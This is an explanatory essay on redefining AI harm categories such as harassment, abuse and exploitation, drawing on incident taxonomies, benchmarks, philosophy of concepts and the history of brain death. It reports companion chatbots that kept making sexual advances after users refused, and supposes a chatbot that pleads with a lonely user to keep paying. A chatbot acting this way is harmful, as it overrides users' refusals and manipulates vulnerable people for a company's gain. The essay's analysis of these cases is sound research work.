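# How AI harm categories should be redefined when new technology strains moral concepts

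## What is an AI harm category, and what does its definition decide?

An AI harm category is a named kind of harm, such as harassment, abuse or exploitation, that people use to classify what AI systems do or help people do. Developers, regulators and researchers organise these categories and their definitions into harm taxonomies, which they use to write rules, label data, test models and record incidents. Most of the names are much older than AI and come from ordinary moral language and law. They got their meaning from cases with a human wrongdoer, a human victim and an event that really took place. AI systems now produce cases that lack one or more of these, so the people who maintain the taxonomies have to decide whether the old names still apply.

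A companion chatbot, an app that offers conversation and something like friendship, may make sexual advances to a user who wants only company, and continue after the user tells it to stop. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, quote a Replika user who repeatedly turned the chatbot down but found that "it continued to make sexual advances". Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, counted 177 app-store reviews that complained of persistent misbehaviour.

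If the user complains, people have to decide whether to record what happened as "harassment" on an incident form, whether the company's usage policy forbids it under that name, and whether the model should lose marks for it on a safety test, and in which category. They can agree about every message in the chat log and still disagree on these questions because they define harassment differently.

### Where people rely on harm definitions

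Harm definitions matter in statutes, usage policies, model specifications, incident databases, and the classifiers and benchmarks that sort and score a model's output.

A statute's definition of a harm decides who can be punished or made to pay damages. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which applies in England and Wales, doesn't define harassment. It covers a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, and the law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a court judges the defendant's knowledge by what a reasonable person with the same information would think. Repeated messages after a refusal look like a course of conduct, but a chatbot has no legal personality, so a claimant would have to sue the company behind it. McGlynn and colleagues expect it to be hard to prove that the company knew, or ought to have known, that it was harassing anyone. Under the Equality Act 2010, unwanted sexual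 conduct can count as harassment because of its effect on a person's dignity or surroundings, whatever anyone intended. The same chat log could therefore be harassment under the Equality Act but not under the 1997 Act.

A usage policy is a company's rules for its customers, and its definitions determine which requests the company refuses and whose accounts it closes. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, prohibits sexual harassment in its policies. McGlynn and colleagues looked for a public document covering the model's own part in abusive role play and found none. Such a policy treats harassment as something a customer does, so the chatbot in the example breaks no rule by continuing, because it is not a customer.

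A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, and how it defines a harm affects what the model will refuse or stop doing. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells ChatGPT not to harass people or abuse them needlessly, except when someone has clearly requested it. That rule at least binds the model and not the user. But McGlynn and colleagues found no explanation in it of how the model should recognise "stop" or "I'm uncomfortable" as a withdrawal of consent, so the rule helps only if the model already treats continuing after such words as harassment.

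A classifier is a program that sorts messages under labels, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method of scoring the replies. Both depend on an operational definition, the instructions a person or program follows to decide whether an item belongs in a category. Luka, the company that makes Replika, sorts messages as safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. An advance that the user invited and one that the user has just refused could both be labeled "romantic". MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots in its AILuminate benchmark. A chatbot that gives fewer than half as many violating replies as a reference system earns "Very Good", and one that gives more than three times as many earns "Poor". An unpleasant reply that falls outside every definition doesn't count as violating, so it cannot lower the grade.

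The definition of AI harm affects how many incidents a database counts. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository are two public databases whose editors gather reports of AI systems causing harm. Both showed steep growth, but Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, noticed that the two totals differed substantially. They thought this was likely because the editors had different ideas of what an AI harm is and collected reports in different ways.

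A single clause in a definition can exclude an incident from a harm category. Hoffmann and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), require a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour. This rules out the case of a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, since staff had neglected to set the brakes after a maintenance check. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 meets the requirement because its software had difficulty classifying a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

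### The same case under several taxonomies

People who write taxonomies of AI harm know that the existing ones do not match. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) complained that earlier lists suffer from "inconsistent nomenclature and definitions" and "mean different things to different people". Their own list, for the AIAAIC Repository, has nine harm types and sixty-nine specific harms. To make its definitions more consistent, they tested it over nine rounds in which volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, compared the cases they disagreed on, and adjusted the wording. They expected agreement to rise but probably never be perfect, partly because new uses of the technology would keep appearing.

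Hoffmann and Frase reached nearly the opposite conclusion after annotating about a hundred incidents. They supply a frame and tell its users to "create a customized framework", with their own definitions of each category and even of "AI", because ideas of harm vary with local law, social norms and experience. Their annotators agreed most readily about deaths and much less about intangible harms. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would consider this an inconvenience, while others would see emotional distress to the fans or the referee. When CSET's researchers adapted the frame for the AI Incident Database, they chose to record three intangible harms (detrimental content, differential treatment and violations of rights) and left psychological harm for a possible later edition.

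*AILuminate* (2025), the paper that sets out the MLCommons benchmark, presents its definitions as a baseline "for all models in all regions", and annotators must apply them whatever their personal views. MLCommons still listed twelve hazard categories in mid-2026. The table compares the closest of these with the other definitions, including the one that McGlynn and colleagues wrote specifically for chatbots.

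| Source | Category | Definition | The chatbot that ignores "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Harassment/abuse/intimidation | Online behaviour, sexual harassment included, that makes people "feel alarmed or threatened" | Counts if the user felt alarmed or threatened |
| Hoffmann and Frase | None for harassment; users may add one | AI harm in general: harm "directly linked to the behavior of an AI system" | Depends on the customised version |
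| *AILuminate* | Sex-related crimes | Replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes, among them "sexual harassment (physical, verbal, or visual)" | Doubtful |
| *AILuminate* | Child sexual exploitation | Replies that "contain, describe, enable, encourage, or endorse" the sexual abuse of under-18s | Irrelevant if everyone involved is an adult |
| *AILuminate* | Sexual content | Replies that "contain pornography or engage the user in direct erotic chat" | Counts if explicit enough, wanted or not |
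| McGlynn and colleagues | Chatbot-driven sexual harassment | "Unwanted conduct of a sexual nature" that violates a user's dignity or creates a hostile environment | Counts; the authors mention persistence after objections |

The AIAAIC wording depends on whether someone feels alarmed or threatened. McGlynn and colleagues quote a Replika user who was "disgusted", which is neither, so a strict annotator would have to file that complaint under another category, perhaps loss of dignity.

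The verbs in the definitions matter more in AILuminate. A reply fails under child sexual exploitation if it contains or describes abuse, but under sex-related crimes it fails only if it enables, encourages or endorses such a crime. That wording suits the case of a user who wants help harassing a colleague. A chatbot that harasses the person it is talking to does not obviously enable, encourage or endorse a crime. An annotator could argue that persisting amounts to endorsement, but that reading is strained. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the test prompts also represent a user "with malicious intent or intent to self-harm", whereas the user in the companion case is harmed without intending harm to anyone.

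That leaves sexual content, a category in which it makes no difference whether the user welcomed the message. It is also one of two categories that implementers may leave out, because some products offer erotic chat, and a companion app with an erotic mode has a better reason than most to do so. Each test in the benchmark consists of one prompt and one reply, so it cannot detect a chatbot that persists after the user refuses, and MLCommons excludes hazards that need repeated interaction. These limits are defensible for a test of content, and the AILuminate paper says that its taxonomy is not a tool for assessing the risk of actual harm. Still, a company could in principle report an "Excellent" grade for a chatbot that treats its users in this way.

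Other testers have chosen differently. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists harassment and sexual content as separate risks. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) uses a language model to judge 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations across ten models. A tester using that format could at least simulate the refusal and see what happens next.

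### Why a longer definition is not enough

People use a word such as "harassment" to express a concept, which is a way of grouping cases. The word's extension is the set of cases it applies to when used that way. AIAAIC and MLCommons both use the word "harassment", but with different extensions, since a frightened Replika user's complaint belongs in one and perhaps not in the other. They may not share a concept either.

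A more detailed definition often solves the problem. MLCommons, for example, could add "or commit" to its clause on sex-related crimes. But the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, in "Verifiability" (1945), gave a reason to think that no definition will ever cover every case. Suppose that the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. The rules for the word "cat" don't settle whether it would still be one, because nobody had such a case in mind. However many rules people add, another surprise remains possible. Waismann called this feature open texture and distinguished it from vagueness, which more exact rules can cure.

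H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart argued that because the people who made the rule did not foresee the toy, they never settled how much peace in the park they would give up for the children who enjoy such things. An official who rules on the toy has to make that choice for them. Harassment rules have a similar gap. Human harassers both feel contempt for a refusal and impose unwanted advances, so lawmakers seldom had to decide which they mainly objected to. A chatbot can impose unwanted advances but, on most accounts, feels no contempt for anybody.

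People also disagree about cases that everyone foresaw. W. B. Gallie, in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), argued that disputes over the correct use of some concepts, such as democracy and art, are endless but reasonable. Such a concept has several parts, people rank the parts differently, and no neutral test can settle the ranking. Gallie was writing about achievements that people value, so harm words fit his account only loosely. For harm words, it is enough to call a concept contested when competent users dispute its correct application, partly because they disagree about values. The referee's bald head is a small example, and Abercrombie and colleagues concede the general point when they write that "taxonomies are political projects".

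Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), drew attention to words such as "treachery", "brutality" and "courage", which both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these thick terms. "Harassment" is one, because it describes conduct and condemns it, while "sexual content" is much closer to plain description. Classifying the chatbot's messages as harassment therefore makes an accusation that classifying them as sexual content does not, though it may be unclear against whom. McGlynn and colleagues faced this problem when they chose the label "chatbot-driven". They preferred it to "perpetrator" because it describes the acts without attributing responsibility, yet their own definition calls the chatbot the "initiator and perpetrator" of the abuse.

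Thick terms pose a practical problem for anyone who writes instructions for annotators. R. M. Hare held that one can split such a term into a description and a separate judgement of approval or disapproval. If so, a benchmark team can turn the description into a checklist and leave the moral judgement to others. Williams doubted that the two can be separated, because he thought a person who does not grasp why people object to brutality cannot reliably tell which new cases they would call brutal. The AILuminate instruction to set personal views aside is sensible because it helps keep ratings consistent, and it probably causes few errors in familiar cases. But if Williams is right, a checklist will go wrong on a case like the persistent chatbot unless the people writing it have first thought about what makes harassment bad.

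This kind of thinking is called conceptual engineering. It involves assessing concepts and deliberately changing them, replacing them or adding new ones, rather than only analysing the ones people already have. For harassment, it means asking which definition a court, a developer or the keeper of an incident database should adopt, given what each needs the category for.

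## How does new technology strain a moral concept?

New technology often strains a moral concept by separating features that used to occur together. For example, a chatbot that keeps making advances after a user refuses them probably lacks a human harasser's contempt for the refusal. Philosophers of technology call this conceptual disruption, meaning a challenge to a concept, often from new technology, that leaves people unsure how to classify cases.

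The uncertainty matters because people attach norms to concepts. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, point out that even the word "curtain" carries expectations about what to do with the cloth. When people cannot tell whether to call something harassment, they don't know whether anyone owes an apology or should lose an account over it.

### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

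Hopster and Löhr distinguish three kinds of disruption. One is a conceptual gap, where no existing concept fits the new thing. Artificial wombs may create such a gap. Hopster et al. (2023) observe in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* that "giving birth" involves two living beings, while taking a baby out of a machine involves only one, so people may want another word for it.

In a conceptual overlap, more than one concept or reading fits, and the norms that go with them conflict. Suppose a robot talks and acts exactly like a devoted lover. Someone who judges love by behaviour would say the robot loves its owner, while someone who judges it by feelings and intentions would disagree. The answer could affect whether the robot and its owner may register a partnership, or whether a married owner is committing adultery. Hopster and Löhr expect the robot industry to favour the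 behavioural reading because it helps sales.

In a conceptual misalignment, people apply an existing concept easily, but doing so works against values they hold on reflection. Agency is an example. In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, describing them as "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. A group of AI ethicists at the DAIR Institute objected that this language credits software with agency, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". If they are right, people readily call a chatbot an "agent", and doing so helps its developer avoid blame. Misalignments are hard to notice because nobody feels unsure how to classify anything. They also depend heavily on values, and someone who thinks language models really are agents will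 see no misalignment here.

The three kinds are not always easy to tell apart. Hopster et al. concede that one person may see a missing concept where another sees two conflicting ones. They add that some concepts were never settled enough for technology to upset them, and that others can be extended to new cases without trouble. For instance, people began to speak of "genetic privacy" without any obvious confusion about privacy.

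### The ventilator and brain death

The conceptual disruption that doctors and lawyers went through over the meaning of death is unusually well documented. Before mechanical ventilators, the brain, heart and lungs always failed together, because the brain dies without blood and breathing stops without signals from the brain, so nobody had to decide which failure was death. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) recounts that by the 1960s, ventilators could maintain breathing and circulation in patients who had no awareness or brain-stem reflexes and could not breathe on their own.

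If these patients were alive, switching off the ventilator might count as killing them, and American doctors had no consistently accepted way to withdraw treatment from a living comatose patient until well into the 1970s. If they were dead, the hospital could free the bed, and surgeons could remove organs while blood was still circulating.

In 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed treating irreversible coma as death. Its criteria included absent brain-stem reflexes, no spontaneous breathing and a flat electroencephalogram. The main reasons it gave were practical, namely the burden on patients and families and the cost of care.

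The question soon reached the courts. In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had reached the hospital about twenty hours earlier with a brain haemorrhage from a fall. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated. In 1970, Kansas had passed the first brain death statute at the request of a transplant programme. It defined death in two ways, one based on circulation and breathing and the other on the brain, and critics complained that it seemed to create two kinds of death.

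People also disagreed about how much of the brain had to fail. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought that permanent loss of consciousness was enough, since consciousness is what matters about being human. Paul Byrne, a neonatologist, and two co-authors held that loss of function never proves destruction, so doctors should regard every comatose patient as living. Most participants settled on a middle position, the loss of all function in the whole brain. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute of 1981, added that standard to the older circulatory one. Its drafters left open how the two are related because they wanted every state to adopt the act, and thirty-seven states now have it.

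Hopster and Löhr treat this as a conceptual gap. In their account, medicine lacked a concept for the new condition, "brain death" supplied one, and people could go on using "alive" and "dead" as before. That is simpler than Clinton's history, in which the Harvard committee reclassified a group of patients from alive to dead rather than adding a third status, and people objected for that reason.

In *Conceptualising conceptual resilience. A comparative approach*, Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026) use a different scheme, which Marchiori helped to develop in earlier work. It divides disruptions into gaps and conflicts. A gap exists when no concept fits a phenomenon as precisely as people need. A conflict exists when the principles built into a concept clash with one another, with facts or with values. The other scheme calls a clash with values misalignment. On this account, the ventilator first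 caused a conflict, because a patient who could not breathe unaided but whose heart still beat counted as dead by one familiar sign and alive by another. The gap appeared after doctors had decided to judge death by the brain and needed a name for dead patients whose hearts still beat. This account fits the history better. It also suggests that people who maintain harm taxonomies cannot settle a conflict by adding a new label, although they can fill a gap that way.

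The two-part scheme also grades disruptions from mild to severe, according to how urgently people need a change. The ventilator case was severe because hospitals had to treat each patient as either alive or dead while philosophers were still debating the question. By the same measure, the chatbot that ignores "stop" is a milder problem for the editor of an incident database, who can file the complaint under two headings and add a note. It is more serious for a court, which has to decide whether harassment took place.

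### Repairing a concept or improving it

Most conceptual engineers present their work as amelioration, the attempt to make a concept serve some purpose better than it now does. Sally Haslanger's proposals about gender are the usual example. Hopster and Löhr think responses to disruptive technology usually have a more modest aim, which they call conceptual adaptation. People adapt their concepts so that they still serve their old purpose in changed circumstances. Sometimes this means defending a concept against change, as the DAIR ethicists did with agency.

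Hopster and Löhr compare three points in time. At the first, there are no ventilators, and nobody needs a concept of brain death. At the second, ventilators exist and people are confused. At the third, people have the new concept. The third is better than the second but not obviously better than the first, so Hopster and Löhr describe the whole episode as adaptation.

They also concede that preventing a decline "might itself be regarded as a kind of improvement". This weakens the argument from the timeline, because someone trying to improve a concept also compares the proposal with the unsatisfactory present, and rarely with a time before the problem arose. Adaptation and amelioration can still differ in their standard of success. An adaptation succeeds if the revised concept does what the old one did, while an amelioration may aim at something the old one never did.

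By that standard brain death is a mixed case. Keeping a clear line between patients and corpses was already part of the concept's purpose. Making organs available for transplant was a new purpose, and transplant doctors asked for the Kansas law. *Reengineering the Concept of Emergency Care* cites the redefinition of death as a precedent for amelioration, because the circulatory definition no longer fitted what ventilators had made possible. A defender of adaptation would give nearly the same reason. The thesis is therefore more convincing as advice about where to start than as a description of what people aim at. The advice is to find out what a concept did for its users before the disruption, and what it would take to keep that up.

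In *Needs of the mind*, Queloz (2026) agrees that concepts should adapt but argues that people's current needs, rather than the concepts' old functions, should be the main guide. These needs arise from people's concerns, capacities and circumstances. An unprecedented situation may call for a concept that does something no earlier concept did. An old function may also have served some people at the expense of others, who need it to end.

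*Which Concept of Concept for Conceptual Engineering?* notes that the concept of sexual harassment helps victims make sense of what they went through in a hostile workplace. It could also help a Replika user who feels disgusted and cannot say why. The concept also helps an employer identify the colleague who deserves discipline, but that function has no obvious counterpart when the advances come from software. The principle "preserve the function" leaves open which of these two functions to preserve, so it is more useful here to ask what the user needs. The user needs a name for the experience and a company that has to answer the complaint, and probably has little need to identify a culprit within the chat.

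### Whether a new concept restores moral guidance

After a disruption, people want to know what to do as well as what to call things. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, argues that philosophers often overstate how far conceptual engineering can help people decide what to do. On this view, an engineered concept gives guidance only if it engages with the underlying moral considerations. Halsband also uses brain death as the test case and recommends reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise both until they fit. *Re-engineering contested concepts* similarly proposes using this method to rework concepts and justify moral views at the same time.

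According to *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, the concept of brain death gained ground alongside changes in moral norms, rights and duties. The term did not by itself make it acceptable to disconnect a patient. The drafters of the 1981 act deliberately avoided the deeper questions, yet doctors could follow the resulting rule for decades. But life-support technology kept advancing, and in 2020 the Uniform Law Commission set out to revise the act. Its working group could not agree, and the commission paused the effort indefinitely in 2023. Clinton traces the continuing confusion to the ambiguities the drafters left. So people can apply a definition for a long time without agreeing on the reasons for it, but they will need those reasons when they have to revise it.

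It helps to know which part of a definition people are revising. *The Definition of Death*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates what death is from how anyone can know that it has happened. Knowing that it has happened requires a general standard, such as the loss of all brain function, and clinical tests that show whether a patient meets it. Beecher thought that doctors could change the criteria without changing the philosophical definition. A benchmark team's instructions to its annotators are like the clinical tests, and the team can make them very exact before anyone has agreed on what harassment is.

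### Why some concepts hold up better than others

Some concepts survive technological change almost intact. Marchiori and Sta. Maria call this conceptual resilience, the capacity of a concept to keep functioning under pressure. They stress that a concept that has not been disturbed has not yet shown resilience. Similarly, a reinforced building that is still standing after an earthquake has proved its strength only if it was in the affected zone. The concept of harassment may have seemed resilient for a long time partly because every harasser was human.

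Marchiori and Sta. Maria treat resilience as a matter of degree. A concept can be resilient by staying the same, as "contract" largely must if people are to rely on their agreements, or by adapting, as "sustainability" does when environmental science advances. They also discuss legal liability, where lawmakers introduced strict liability for cases in which a claimant cannot or need not prove intent or negligence, such as damage done by someone's pet. Liability still allocated responsibility, though the older, fault-based version now applied to fewer cases. This is a promising precedent for harm words that have lost the element of intent, and lawyers already discuss strict liability for AI systems. Marchiori and Sta. Maria take no position on whether resilience is desirable, which is wise, because a bad concept can be resilient too.

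The first of the two ways is based largely on Lundgren's 2024 argument that people can design concepts to withstand disruption. His example is information security. The standard definition requires that information be available to authorised users on demand. A time lock is a counterexample because it makes information more secure by temporarily keeping everyone out. Lundgren and Niklas Möller had proposed that information is secure for a stakeholder when every agent has "just the appropriate access" to it. No new device can refute this definition, because what counts as appropriate changes with the circumstances.

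A harm taxonomy could copy the method and define harassment as inappropriate treatment of a person. The definition would still work after almost any change in technology, but two annotators who disagreed about the chatbot before would now disagree about what "inappropriate" means. Lundgren expects users to work out the stakeholder's needs and then set criteria for the particular case. A security team can do this for one client, but a benchmark team that wants the same result from hundreds of annotators has to write the criteria down, and the next unexpected case can expose problems in those criteria.

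### Harassment, abuse and exploitation in parts

A typical case of harassment has at least eight elements. An actor intends to bother a target and repeatedly does something the target does not want. This conduct reaches the target through some medium, such as speech or the post, and has an effect, such as fear or humiliation. Few definitions require all eight elements. The Protection from Harassment Act requires at least two occasions when there is a single victim, while under the Equality Act one serious incident can be enough, and neither requires intent. These differences seldom mattered when ordinary cases had all eight elements.

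Abuse is mistreatment, typically by someone who has power over the victim or has the victim's trust. Whether the treatment is unwanted matters less here, since a child's apparent agreement doesn't excuse abuse. Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, usually of some weakness or need. Exploitation requires a beneficiary, which the other two words don't, and the victim can be willing. People can gladly agree to an exploitative bargain and even gain from it.

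The table applies the three-part scheme to cases that current technology makes possible. In several rows another classification would be defensible.

| Case | Word | Element removed or blurred | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot continues its advances after a refusal | Harassment | Actor and intent: no person wrote the messages or meant them | Overlap of harassment and product defect |
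| A user asks for a character who ignores refusals, then types "stop" | Harassment | Unwantedness: the word may be part of the scene | Overlap of harassment and fiction |
| Hundreds of AI agents, each working for a different person, contact the same stranger once | Harassment | Repetition: the stranger is swamped, but no sender repeats anything | Gap: "nuisance" fits, but too loosely |
| Someone generates a sexual image of an acquaintance and shows it to nobody | Harassment | Medium and effect: nothing reaches the target | Gap, unless a rule names the act itself |
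| One user's avatar gropes another's in virtual reality | Harassment | Conduct and medium: the victim sees contact, but nobody touches anybody | Overlap of harassment and sexual assault |
| A user torments a companion chatbot | Abuse | Target: there may be nobody to suffer | Misalignment, on some views |
| A companion chatbot pleads with a lonely user not to cancel a subscription | Exploitation | Actor and beneficiary come apart: the chatbot pleads and the company gets the money | Misalignment, if the word blames only the chatbot |
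| One person uses a language model to write a hundred threats to a former partner | Harassment | None | None |

A new capability can make a harm worse without straining the concept that covers it, as with the threats to the former partner. The model makes threats easier to produce and perhaps more frightening, which may be a reason for stricter enforcement, but everyone can still classify them as threats.

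Two sets of norms overlap in the case of the persistent chatbot. Harassment calls for blame and an apology, while a product defect calls for a repair and perhaps a refund. A company might reasonably prefer the behavior to be called a defect. Both descriptions can be true, so people need to choose between them only where the norms conflict, for example when a regulator must decide whether to treat the company as a wrongdoer or as the maker of a faulty product.

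Whether the tormented chatbot is a case of misalignment depends on what people believe about AI systems. Hopster et al. discuss Joanna Bryson's worry that treating robots as beings people can owe something to would disrupt the moral system and make society harder to govern. On that view, calling the torment "abuse" is a natural mistake. Someone who thinks the chatbot might suffer would instead see the misalignment in current usage, because it leaves out a victim.

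The DAIR ethicists' complaint also applies to the pleading chatbot. "The chatbot exploited a lonely man" sounds natural, but it leaves out the company that designed the product and collects the fee. An incident form with separate fields for the system that acted and the organisation that gained would still identify the company, whatever the form's editors decide about the word "exploited".

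## Should a definition record how a word is used or improve it?

The editor of an incident database could give "harassment" a descriptive definition, which aims to capture how people use the word or what it actually refers to. Or the editor could choose an ameliorative definition because it serves a stated purpose better than current usage does. The two usually agree about familiar cases. Where they disagree, the editor may repeat the mistakes of current usage by following it, or mislead readers by departing from it.

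### Three kinds of inquiry

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguished three ways to answer a question such as "What is knowledge?" or "What is gender?":

- Conceptual inquiry asks what concept people have. Inquirers can use reflective equilibrium to find out.
- Descriptive inquiry asks what kind of thing, if any, people are talking about. Researchers gather typical examples and investigate what they have in common.
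- Ameliorative inquiry asks what the point of having the concept is, and which concept would serve that point best.

Haslanger at first called ameliorative inquiry "analytical" and renamed it in *What Are We Talking About?* (2005).

A conceptual inquirer might ask annotators whether one message after a refusal counts as harassment. A descriptive inquirer might read several hundred complaints and discover that most came from people who could not easily get away. An ameliorative inquirer would first ask what the court, company or database is meant to do with the complaints. Conceptual and descriptive inquiry both lead to descriptive definitions, because both try to describe existing usage accurately.

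Haslanger's own ameliorative proposal defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom society systematically subordinates because of bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Few people would give that definition if asked. Haslanger wanted a concept that would help to fight injustice, and wrote that "the responsibility is ours to define them for our purposes". But she also held that redefining an ordinary word in this way should preserve the word's central functions, and that the goals and effects of the change should be politically acceptable.

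Someone who only wants to record how a word is used still has to choose which use to record. Haslanger gives the example of her son's school, where the rule said that pupils who arrived after the 8:25 bell were tardy. His teacher didn't hand in Wednesday's attendance sheet until after the first period, so in practice nobody counted as tardy on Wednesdays. Haslanger calls the explicit, public concept the manifest concept, and the one that people apply in practice the operative concept. The target concept is the one that would best serve their legitimate purposes. A company's written policy on harassment can likewise differ from what its moderators treat as harassment, and someone recording how the company uses the word has to decide which to write down.

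### Carnap's explication

In a footnote, Haslanger connects ameliorative inquiry with what W. V. Quine, following Rudolf Carnap, called explication. Carnap used the term to mean replacing an unclear concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two steps. The inquirer first uses examples to clarify which use of the word is at issue, then gives explicit rules for the new concept.

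Carnap judged the result by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it where it matters, more exact, and fruitful, which for Carnap meant that people can state many general laws with it. If several candidates do well on these three criteria, the simplest is best. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Biologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap simplified to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The new concept excludes whales, but biologists can make more generalizations that are true of everything it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, stresses that he allowed "considerable differences" from the old concept when they served the purpose.

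Explication can also reveal that one word covers two concepts. Scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H. Carnap distinguished absolute confirmation, in which the probability of H given E exceeds some fixed threshold, from incremental confirmation, in which it exceeds the probability that H had before:

- absolute: P(H|E) > t
- incremental: P(H|E) > P(H)

Evidence can confirm a hypothesis incrementally, by making it more probable, or absolutely, by raising its probability above a threshold. A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease incrementally but, if the threshold is 50%, not absolutely. Carl Hempel derived the absurd conclusion that every hypothesis confirms every other from assumptions that each looked plausible. Carnap answered that some of those assumptions hold for incremental confirmation and others for absolute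 confirmation. "Harassment" might similarly mix two concepts, showing contempt for a refusal and imposing unwanted attention. If so, two clear definitions would be better than a compromise between them.

Carnap's criteria only partly suit harm words. Suppose a benchmark team defined harassment as "any sexual message within ten minutes of the word 'stop'". That rule is exact and simple, but it fails on similarity because it misses messages sent after a user types "I'm uncomfortable" and includes those sent after "don't stop". Fruitfulness also needs a different meaning, since people want harm categories mainly to prevent or remedy harm, and only secondarily to state empirical laws. Brun reserves "explication" for work with theoretical aims and expects re-engineering for other purposes to meet other standards.

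*Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) takes a broader view of what can be wrong with a concept. A concept may hamper reasoning or theoretical progress, its meaning may be incoherent, or it may undermine moral or political values. Even an exact definition can therefore need repair. Someone who finds a defect can live with it, improve the concept, abandon it, or replace it for certain purposes.

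### How sexual harassment got its name

The best-known case of people creating a category for a harm that lacked one began at Cornell University, where Carmita Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory in 1966. Clanchy (2023) recounts in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* that a promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and made suggestive gestures in front of her. Wood developed chronic pain in her arm, applied for a transfer without success, and resigned in 1974. When she claimed unemployment benefits and an official asked why she had left, she said her reasons were personal. New York's Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal.

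In 1975 Wood turned to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group. Every member had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for the behaviour. In her memoir *In Our Time* (1999), Susan Brownmiller reports that they had tried phrases such as "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" but wanted a term that covered both subtle and blatant behaviour, and that somebody then suggested "sexual harassment".

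In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker made this story her central example of hermeneutical injustice. She uses the term for cases where people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, largely because their group has had too little influence on how society interprets such things. In Fricker's account, people had no shared concept of sexual harassment, so Wood could not explain the professor's conduct to the official or adequately understand it herself.

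In *White Feminist Gaslighting*, Berenstain rejects Fricker's claim that Wood did not understand what was happening to her. Fricker based the claim on Brownmiller's impressions, not on Wood's own words. At her hearing, Wood described the professor as a "dirty old man" who treated women as "second-class citizens and inferior beings", and she had complained to his superior before resigning. Clanchy also finds the claim hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek out a feminist group. There is much less disagreement that Wood could not make the official understand her.

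Berenstain's larger objection is that Fricker starts the history in 1975 with a group of white activists. Black women had understood the same abuse for generations, especially those who worked in white people's homes. Nancy White, a domestic worker whom the anthropologist John Gwaltney interviewed, explained that white men knew they were in the wrong and carried on because nobody could stop them. Black women also brought several of the first lawsuits. Diane Williams won the first successful one in 1976, and Mechelle Vinson's case reached the Supreme Court ten years later. (Wood's own race is uncertain. Clanchy calls her Black, but Berenstain cites a census entry that lists her as white.)

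If Berenstain is right, the victims understood their experience, and the official's list of acceptable reasons for leaving a job was incomplete. That makes the case more like harm taxonomies, which are also lists that officials use. The editor of such a list should read what complainants have written before concluding that nobody has a concept for their experience.

A new category was only one possible remedy. Clanchy points out that Wood would not have needed to explain herself if the state had paid everyone a sufficient basic income. Similarly, a companion app could give refunds without asking for reasons. This would help users who cannot say what went wrong, but it would give the company less reason to find out.

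### When the word exists and people do not apply it

Adding a category doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Falbo (2022) argues in *Hermeneutical Injustice* that a distorting concept can do as much damage as a missing one. Her main example is Brock Turner, a Stanford swimmer who sexually assaulted Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Turner's supporters knew the word "rapist", but they thought of rapists as monsters and strangers, and of him as a gifted young athlete. One friend wrote to the judge that rape on campuses "isn't always because people are rapists". In Falbo's view, the image of the "golden boy" kept people from applying a concept they already had.

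Turner's case is more complicated than Falbo suggests. California law at the time reserved "rape" for sexual intercourse, and the jury convicted him of other sexual offences, so the problem was partly a narrow definition. Falbo is still right that people can understand a concept and misapply it. She compares someone who knows what fruit is but doesn't realise that an avocado is one.

Falbo's argument gives taxonomy editors a reason to examine neighbouring labels as well as missing ones. An annotator who can use Luka's label "romantic" may apply it to an advance that the user has just refused, without thinking to look for another label. Calling the behaviour of Wood's professor "flirting" had much the same effect in the 1970s. A benchmark team that adds a harassment category may also have to rewrite the instructions for "romantic" to exclude advances after a refusal.

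### Whether the name described a wrong or created a category

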